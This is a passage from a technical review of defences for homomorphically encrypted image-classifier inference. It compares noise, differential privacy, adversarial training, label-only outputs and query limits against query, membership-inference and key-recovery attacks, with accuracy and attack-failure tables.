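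In the abstract, Wang and colleagues write that SIGuard reduces attacks to around random guessing. This holds for the shadow-model attack, which closely resembles the imitation attacker that SIGuard is built to fool. But SIGuard barely weakens the threshold attack on CIFAR-10 or the likelihood-ratio attack on the last two data sets. The 44.05% figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker who reversed every guess would be right 55.95% of the time. SIGuard does better against attackers who name only the records they are surest about. On Location30, with one false alarm allowed per thousand non-members, the likelihood-ratio attack found nearly 10% of the members without SIGuard and less than 1% with it.

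SIGuard doesn't defend against attacks that use only labels, and Wang and colleagues also exclude model copying. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2026) reports lower attack success with dynamically adjusted noise. Either method would be hard to implement on a single server using homomorphic encryption if the noise has to depend on the prediction. Such a server could easily add RobPI's fixed noise, but Xue and colleagues haven't tested that against membership inference.

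### Hiding a search step is easier than hiding a person

Differential privacy would cover all of these attacks, including ones that nobody has invented yet. For Gaussian noise, a convenient version is zero-concentrated differential privacy. A randomised computation *A* has a privacy loss of at most ρ if, for any two data sets *d* and *d*′ that differ in one person's record and every number *a* > 1,

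D*ₐ*(*A*(*d*) ‖ *A*(*d*′)) ≤ ρ*a*.

D*ₐ* is the Rényi divergence of order *a*, which measures how easily someone could tell two probability distributions apart. It is zero if they are identical. If one person's record can change the true answer by at most *S*, called the sensitivity, then Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives

ρ = *S*²/(2σ²).

With a sensitivity of 1 and RobPI's σ of 0.1, the loss is 50 per query. Losses add up, so the total for 300 queries is 15,000. In the (ε, δ) form of differential privacy used for PixelDP, one query corresponds to an ε of about 98 at δ = 0.00001. This allows the probability of an answer to change by a factor of more than 10⁴² when one person's record changes, so the guarantee is worthless.

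A direct calculation shows the same thing. Suppose the score would be 5 if a patient's record was in the training data and 4 if it wasn't. An attacker who sees one noisy score and picks the closer value would be wrong about three times in ten million.

The same noise can still disrupt a query attack, because each step of the attack changes the score only slightly. But to guarantee privacy, the noise has to hide the largest change that any one person's record could cause. To keep the total privacy loss over 300 queries to 0.5, a reasonably strong guarantee, the server would need a σ of about 17. Two classes separated by a score margin of 0.5 would then swap places 49% of the time.

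The sensitivity of 1 is only an example. If one record could never change a score by more than 0.01, the loss would be 0.005 per query and 1.5 over 300 queries, which is a meaningful guarantee. But Xue and colleagues give no such limit, and one would be hard to prove because removing a single record and retraining can change every weight. If the model returns ten probabilities instead of logits, the whole set can't move by more than √2, which gives a loss of up to 100 per query at σ = 0.1.

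A provider can avoid this problem by adding the noise during training. DP-SGD, the standard method, limits how much each record can influence a weight update and adds noise to the update. The privacy guarantee then covers any number of later queries, encrypted or not. But DP-SGD can badly reduce accuracy. In one test by Wang and colleagues, it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.73% to 44.36%.

### Noise that protects the decryption key

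Noise can also protect the client's input, which may leak once the client shares a decrypted answer. Under CKKS, anyone who sees both a ciphertext and its exact decrypted value can recover the secret key. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) summarises this attack, which Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio published in 2021.

In simplified form, a ciphertext consists of two parts, *u* and *v*, where

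*v* = message + error − *u* × key.

To decrypt, the client calculates *v* + *u* × key, which gives the message plus the error. BFV then rounds the error away, but CKKS returns it as part of the answer. Someone who knows this answer can subtract *v* to get *u* × key exactly. This gives ordinary, error-free equations for the key, and one packed ciphertext provides thousands of them.

The server already has the ciphertext it returned, so if a client complains about a result and quotes the scores in full, the server could work out the key and decrypt every input the client has sent under it. Reporting only the winning label doesn't give the server the equations it needs to work out the key. RPNet and RobPI avoid this attack if they run under BFV.

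The remedy is noise flooding, in which the client adds enough fresh Gaussian noise to the decrypted value to hide the original error before sharing it. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) formalises a version that changes only the decryption step. The amount of noise has to suit the computation, and later attacks got around the protection by setting the noise for one computation and then running another. OpenFHE, a widely used encryption library, includes noise flooding, but users have to switch it on. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* leaves it off and claims no protection against this attack.

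The server's defence noise can't replace noise flooding. The server adds the defence noise to the ciphertext, so it is already part of *v* and cancels out. Noise protects the key only if the client adds it after decryption.

The random error in CKKS answers is far too small in ordinary use to provide differential privacy on its own. If it had a standard deviation of one millionth and behaved like independent Gaussian noise, the privacy loss at a sensitivity of 1 would be 500 billion per query. Error large enough to give real privacy would make the answers as inaccurate as any other noise of that size. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) claims only that the error can be useful in combination with a separate method for protecting the output.

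### What a label reveals about the input

Even a predicted label can reveal something about the user. Suppose a health app recommends insulin, and someone looking over the user's shoulder already knows the user's age, sex and height. If the model depends strongly on weight, this observer can use the recommendation to narrow down what the user weighs. Encryption hides the record from the server, but it doesn't prevent this inference.

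*Robust Privacy* uses randomised smoothing to limit what the observer learns. If smoothing certifies that every input within a radius *R* gets the same label, nobody can use the label to tell those inputs apart. The certificate may fail with a small probability α, so an observer who has to choose between the true input and one of its neighbours is right at most 50% + α/2 of the time, or 50.5% at α = 0.01. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs further away, which may get different labels.

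The paper tests this on 100,000 insurance records, with a model that predicts whether a person is at high risk. The attacker knows everything except the person's age. Without protection, a "high risk" label narrowed the possible ages to a median range of 23.5 years. Smoothing with *s* = 0.6 widened the range to 27.7 years and reduced accuracy from 100% to 92.86%. At *s* = 1, the range was 30 years and accuracy was 84.21%. Widening the range by 6.5 years seems too small a gain in privacy to justify losing 16 points of accuracy.

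Smoothing worked better against model inversion, in which a client repeatedly alters an image until it resembles a person in the training data. On a face classifier with 1,000 identities, the attack succeeded for 73% of the people it targeted. With *s* = 0.05 and 100 noisy copies per query, the success rate fell to 21% and accuracy was 98.4%. The 4% rate highlighted in the abstract was measured at *s* = 0.1, but accuracy had already fallen to 81.6% at *s* = 0.08. DP-SGD lowered the success rate to 17% with 61.7% accuracy, while smoothing reached the same rate with 95.0% accuracy.

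This attack looks for small changes to the image that alter the label, and smoothing makes such changes rarer. The paper ran it at its recommended settings, so the results don't show how well it would work with larger changes chosen to overcome the smoothing. DP-SGD also added so little noise that the networks' ε was in the millions, too high for a meaningful formal guarantee.

Smoothing did not prevent copying. In the paper's experiment, a copy trained on a CIFAR-10 model's smoothed labels became less accurate as the noise increased, but so did the original. A client can still learn the overall pattern of answers when smoothing hides the details near one input.

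Under encryption, an honest client can do the smoothing itself, as in the insurance example, and display only the winning label. Smoothing is harder to use against model inversion because the client is the attacker. The client must not see the vote totals, so the server would have to count the votes while they are encrypted.

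## The accuracy lost, compared with other defences

Xue and colleagues don't state how accurate their networks are without a defence, so the accuracy lost to the noise is unknown. With score noise, the CIFAR-10 network classifies 74.10% of clean images correctly, but the main table compares this figure only with other defences. One plot shows clean accuracy at different values of σ. The text about it gives no baseline and states only that RobPI is more accurate than RND-GF (fine-tuning plus input noise) at the same σ.

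### What the noise probably costs

The formula for swapped classes gives a rough estimate of the accuracy lost. Xue and colleagues report that most images have a score margin above 0.5, and noise of σ = 0.1 almost never changes the label of such an image. If the other images make up a fifth of the test set and their margins are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the noise swaps the top two classes in about 11% of them, which changes about 2% of all labels. Accuracy would fall by less than that, because some of the changed labels were already wrong.

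Tests on unencrypted networks suggest a similar loss. Javeri and colleagues found that score noise with σ = 1 lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and by 1.7 points for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

Two of the accuracy differences in the RobPI tests are small enough that they could come from chance in a single training run. Noise training raised clean accuracy by 0.45 points, and score noise beat RND-GF by 0.39 points. In *PAPER*, Chielle, Alam and colleagues (2025) trained each of their polynomial networks ten times with different random starting points, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied with a standard deviation of 0.24 to 0.46 points.

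### The larger cost of a small network

An accuracy of 74% is poor for CIFAR-10, even allowing for the noise. The unencrypted WideResNet-28 that Qin and colleagues used in 2021 reached 96.60%, more than 22 points higher. Noise probably explains a point or two of that gap, and the rest comes from the network itself, which is small, uses square activations and computes with 10-bit numbers. Xue and colleagues don't test the same network with ReLU, so we can't tell from their results how much of the loss is due to the square activations.

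More accurate encrypted networks already existed when RPNet appeared. According to *Towards Deep Encrypted Training*, a 2022 system ran ResNet-20 on encrypted CIFAR-10 images with 91.31% accuracy, although each image took 2,271 seconds. It kept the trained network and approximated ReLU very closely. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) explain in *Optimized Layerwise Approximation for Efficient Private Inference on Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that the usual approximation chains polynomials of degree 15, 15 and 27 into a single polynomial of degree 6,075. They made ResNet-20 about three times faster by choosing a suitable degree for each layer.

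The alternative is to train the network with simple polynomials from the start, as Xue and colleagues did. This used to fail in deep networks, where squaring makes large values grow from layer to layer until training breaks down. To prevent this, Chielle and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective whenever the input to an activation falls outside −2 to 2. With the right penalty and polynomials of degree 2, ResNet-18 reached 93.73% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When the penalty was too weak, its accuracy was only 11% to 15%, close to guessing.

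Al Hossain and Rahman (2025), in *A Training Framework for Optimal and Stable Training of Polynomial Neural Networks*, use a similar penalty that grows exponentially. They also cap the size of each weight update, but not updates to the batch normalisation parameters, which keep the values in each layer on a stable scale. Their ResNet-18 reached 89% accuracy with degree 2 and 91% with degree 4, the same as with ReLU.

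The next table compares ordinary networks with adapted ones. The first five rows, from Chielle and colleagues, give the trained networks' accuracy before encryption. The last two rows give results on encrypted images. The ResNet-20 result is from *NPUFHE* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the ResNet-34 result is from *Towards Deep Encrypted Training*, which tested 1,024 images. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

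| Network or data | Ordinary accuracy | Adapted or encrypted accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 92.57% | 90.41% | 2.2 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 94.84% | 94.06% | 0.8 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 95.23% | 93.86% | 1.4 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 76.58% | 73.93% | 2.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 61.37% | 56.78% | 4.6 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, encrypted | 92.41% | 92.21% | 0.2 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100, encrypted | 76.5% | 74.4% | 2.1 |

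The accuracy gap has almost closed on CIFAR-10 but remains wider on harder data. This supports the argument of Lee and colleagues, who expect simple polynomials to fall behind on large data sets however well they are trained, because accuracy there depends on the exact shape of the activation function. Chielle and colleagues recover some of the lost accuracy by training several networks and averaging their scores. The extra networks fit into unused slots in the same ciphertexts.

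Some high accuracy figures for encrypted inference come from systems that run only part of the model on encrypted data. Elkhatib and colleagues report 94.77% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a vision transformer, but the transformer runs on unencrypted images, and only the final classification step is encrypted. *Pacifo* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) cuts the time for ResNet-20 to 16.9 seconds by letting the client run the early layers itself and encrypt the result. Its networks keep 95% to 99% of their original accuracy.

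Splitting the network this way also helps an attacker. The client knows the weights of the early layers and can encrypt any features, including ones that no image would produce. Li and colleagues assume that clients follow the protocol, since deviating would only make inference fail. This assumption doesn't rule out a client that follows the protocol but submits an adversarial image.

For a provider choosing a system today, the choice of network affects clean accuracy more than the choice of defence. Replacing the RobPI network with one like Chielle and colleagues' ResNet-20 would gain about 20 points, while the defences in RobPI's main table differ by less than 7. Chielle and colleagues' system returns encrypted scores to the client, so a server could add score noise with the same single addition. Their networks behave much more like ordinary ResNets than the RobPI network does, so the tests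 on unencrypted ResNets may be a better guide to how noise would work on them. The server would still have to choose a new σ to suit the scale of their scores.

### Adversarial training alone and with noise

Adversarial training adds no computation to an encrypted query, because the provider does all the extra work before the service opens. In the RobPI tests on CIFAR-10, it was almost as robust as score noise but about six percentage points less accurate on clean images. On the retinal photographs, it stopped more targeted attacks than plain score noise (79.05% against 74.14%) but fewer untargeted ones (37.36% against 49.77%). It was also less accurate on clean photographs (61.37% against 67.91%).

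This was a mild form of adversarial training, since only 10% of the images were adversarial. Xue and colleagues also made those images with SimBA-DCT, a weaker attack than the PI-Attack they used for testing. A larger share of stronger examples might have made the network more robust and probably less accurate. The researchers didn't vary the share, so the comparison doesn't show the best that adversarial training can do.

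Qin and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks published by other researchers, with and without input noise. These networks tolerate noise well, so Qin and colleagues could raise it to ν = 0.05. The table gives attack failure rates with up to 10,000 queries. The CIFAR-10 network is WideResNet-28, and the ImageNet network is ResNet-50.

| Data and defence | Clean accuracy | Square | SimBA | NES | Bandit |
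|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 96.60% | 2% | 4% | 1% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 89.48% | 49.9% | 63.5% | 80.7% | 62.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training and noise | 87.40% | 73.0% | 91.2% | 84.2% | 89.1% |
| ImageNet, none | 74.90% | 0% | 28.1% | 0% | 2% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 61.60% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 72.4% | 41.6% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training and noise | 58.15% | 38.6% | 95.3% | 86.4% | 81.0% |

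On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowers accuracy by about seven points, and adding noise lowers it by another two. The share of images on which Square fails rises by 23 points when the noise is added. The combination lowers accuracy much more on ImageNet, by almost 17 points, and Square still succeeds on most images.

Multiplying clean accuracy by the attack's failure rate gives a rough estimate of the share of images still classified correctly under attack, assuming the attack starts only from images the network gets right. For the Square attack on CIFAR-10, this gives about 35% for RND-GF, 45% for adversarial training and 64% for adversarial training with noise. For untargeted attacks on the RobPI network, it gives 33% for adversarial training, 42% for score noise and 47% for score noise with noise training.

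Adversarial training and noise also cover different weaknesses. An attacker can average away the noise or prepare images on a substitute model, and in both cases the network itself has to resist the altered image. Adversarial training strengthens the network, and noise slows the search for the adversarial inputs that remain. Xue and colleagues didn't combine adversarial training with score noise, although a provider could do so without extra work per query.

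### Returning only the label

If the server returned only the highest-scoring class, honest users would get the same labels, and attackers would lose the scores that guide their search. TFHE can do this with table look-ups, and the digit classifier that Chaturvedi and colleagues attacked worked this way. Under CKKS, the server first has to find the highest of ten encrypted scores.

The chain of polynomials that Lee and colleagues describe can be used to estimate the multiplicative depth of finding the highest of ten scores. The chain approximates the sign of a number, and the sign of the difference between two scores shows which is higher. Its three parts have a depth of at least 4, 4 and 5, or 13 in total. Ten scores form 45 pairs, and the server can compare all of them at once in a single ciphertext. The top class must score higher than the other nine, so the server multiplies nine comparison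 results for each class, which adds a depth of four and brings the total to about 17.

Chielle and colleagues reduced the depth of their entire ResNet-18 to about 35, and by letting pairs of multiplications share a level, they needed only 18 levels and no bootstrapping. Their settings provide 130 bits of security, barely above the usual standard of 128, so adding the comparisons would require larger ciphertexts or bootstrapping, and either would slow down every query. That may be acceptable in a system that already uses bootstrapping, but it takes far more computation than one addition.

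The result may also reveal more than a label. When two scores are nearly equal, an approximate comparison gives an in-between value that changes smoothly with the gap between them. An attacker whose input is near the boundary between two classes could use this value like a score. The server could sharpen the answer with more polynomials, but that would add depth.

Even a true label doesn't stop the search, as SignFlip's success against an undefended ResNet-50 showed.

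### Reshaping the scores

Two defences from earlier sections, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) and Gradient Confusion, change the scores to mislead the attacker but are designed to keep the top-scoring class the same.

AAA and Gradient Confusion both work better than noise on ordinary networks. In Javeri and colleagues' test on ResNet-18 with up to 1,000 queries, the Square attack succeeded on 64.09% of images with score noise, 43.41% with AAA and 30.71% with Gradient Confusion. On a vision transformer, AAA did better than Gradient Confusion against Square (26.74% against 33.83%). But it did worse there when the attacker adapted to the defence, with the better of two adapted attacks succeeding on 40.53% of images with AAA and 30.12% with Gradient Confusion.

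These methods also distort the confidence values that an honest user sees, which clean accuracy doesn't measure. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Javeri and colleagues added up the changes to all the class probabilities, which can total at most 2. The average was 0.11 for input noise, 0.26 for score noise, 0.28 for AAA and 0.58 for Gradient Confusion. Gradient Confusion would therefore be worse than noise for a doctor who wants to know whether the model is 55% or 95% sure.

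Neither method suits encrypted inference. Gradient Confusion adds only about 15% to the running time of an unencrypted network, but the backward pass and optimiser it needs for each query are impractical on ciphertexts. AAA is more promising because it needs only the scores, but as Javeri and colleagues ran it, it takes 100 optimisation steps per query and the server must know which classes have the highest scores.

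A classifier with two classes might avoid that problem. Its margin is one score minus the other, so the server could reshape it with a polynomial without making any comparisons. An attacker could still exploit the fixed pattern, as the Pendulum attack does with ordinary AAA.

### Proving that an input is well formed

A server that can't see an image could demand a cryptographic proof about it. Xue and colleagues point out that MUSE, the protocol against malicious clients, doesn't defend against adversarial inputs.

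In principle, a client could prove that every encrypted pixel lies in the permitted range without revealing the pixels. This would stop clients from sending the enormous values that make it easy to copy a linear layer, and ensure that Kern and colleagues' guarantee against overflows applies. It would also restrict PI-Attack slightly. As printed, the attack has no check that its altered pixels stay in range, and one step of 1.5 can change a pixel by up to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the proof would not block an adversarial image whose pixels are all in range.

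A proof of origin would be more useful. If a camera signed each photograph, the client could prove that the encrypted image matches the signed one, and any later alteration would make the proof fail. This suits the insurance example, where the photograph is supposed to show a real car. It wouldn't stop someone from photographing a printed adversarial pattern, and it would exclude images from cameras that don't sign them. In a split system like Pacifo, the client would also have to prove that it had run the early layers correctly. Xue and colleagues don't consider either proof, so their results don't show how much overhead the proofs would add.

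### Limiting the number of queries

A query limit takes almost no computation and leaves the model's accuracy unchanged. On its own, though, it has to be very strict, because PI-Attack fooled the undefended retinopathy network on 89.92% of images with about 50 queries per image. A hospital could easily send more than 50 scans in a day. An attacker can also spread the queries over several accounts.

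Query limits are more effective with a defence that slows the search. In Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, successful Square attacks took 137 queries on average against the undefended network and 1,170 against the one with adversarial training and noise. A limit of a few hundred queries would allow many attacks on the undefended network but would probably stop most attacks on the defended one. Input noise alone doesn't reliably slow the search. On ImageNet, it raised the average only from 76.5 to 81.5 queries.

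To limit queries, the provider must count images rather than uploads. The batch system in *Towards Deep Encrypted Training*, for example, packs up to 32 images into one set of ciphertexts, so a limit of 300 uploads would allow up to 9,600 queries.

Slow encryption also limits attacks, but less than it used to. Ke and colleagues processed an encrypted CIFAR-10 image in 810.70 seconds on an ordinary processor and 9.87 seconds on an AI accelerator chip. At these speeds, an attack with 300 queries would take almost three days on the processor and 49 minutes on the chip.

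### The defences side by side

The table below brings together the main results. The letters mark separate tests, and **only rows with the same letter can be compared**, because the networks, attacks and query limits differ:

- A is the RobPI network on CIFAR-10, under untargeted PI-Attack with about 200 queries.
- B is Qin and colleagues' WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10, under Square with up to 10,000 queries and settings tuned for the attacker.
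- C is Javeri and colleagues' ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under Square with up to 1,000 queries.
- D is Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with a certificate instead of an attack.
- E is Nguyen and colleagues' ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, under the label-only SignFlip attack.

Even within A, the undefended row is only a rough guide, because the attack in that row used half as many queries. Only the A rows come from a network built for encryption. The added-computation column describes what each method would require on ciphertexts, even if researchers have tested it only without encryption. Query limits and input proofs are missing because none of these tests measured them.

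| Test | Method | Clean accuracy | Attack failure rate | Added computation per encrypted query | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Not reported | 5.62%, with half the queries | None | None |
| A | Input noise and fine-tuning | 73.71% | 10.39% | One addition | No minimum effect |
| A | Adversarial training | 67.88% | 49.08% | None | None |
| A | Score noise | 74.10% | 56.17% | One addition | Exact chance of misreading one comparison |
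| A | Score noise and noise training | 74.55% | 63.36% | One addition | Exact chance of misreading one comparison |
| B | None | 96.60% | 2% | None | None |
| B | Input noise and fine-tuning | 92.40% | 37.8% | One addition | No minimum effect |
| B | Adversarial training | 89.48% | 49.9% | None | None |
| B | Adversarial training and input noise | 87.40% | 73.0% | One addition | No minimum effect |
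| C | Score noise | 0.6 points lost | 35.91% | One addition | Exact chance of misreading one comparison |
| C | AAA | 0.1 points lost | 56.59% | Comparisons and an optimiser | None |
| C | Gradient Confusion | No loss | 69.29% | Comparisons, a backward pass and an optimiser | Minimum chance of misreading a small step |
| D | Randomised smoothing, *s* = 0.25 | 67% | 49% of all images correct and certified | Hundreds or thousands of runs of the network | No change below 0.5 alters a certified label |
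| E | Label only | No loss | 20.5% of all images still correct | Comparisons | None |
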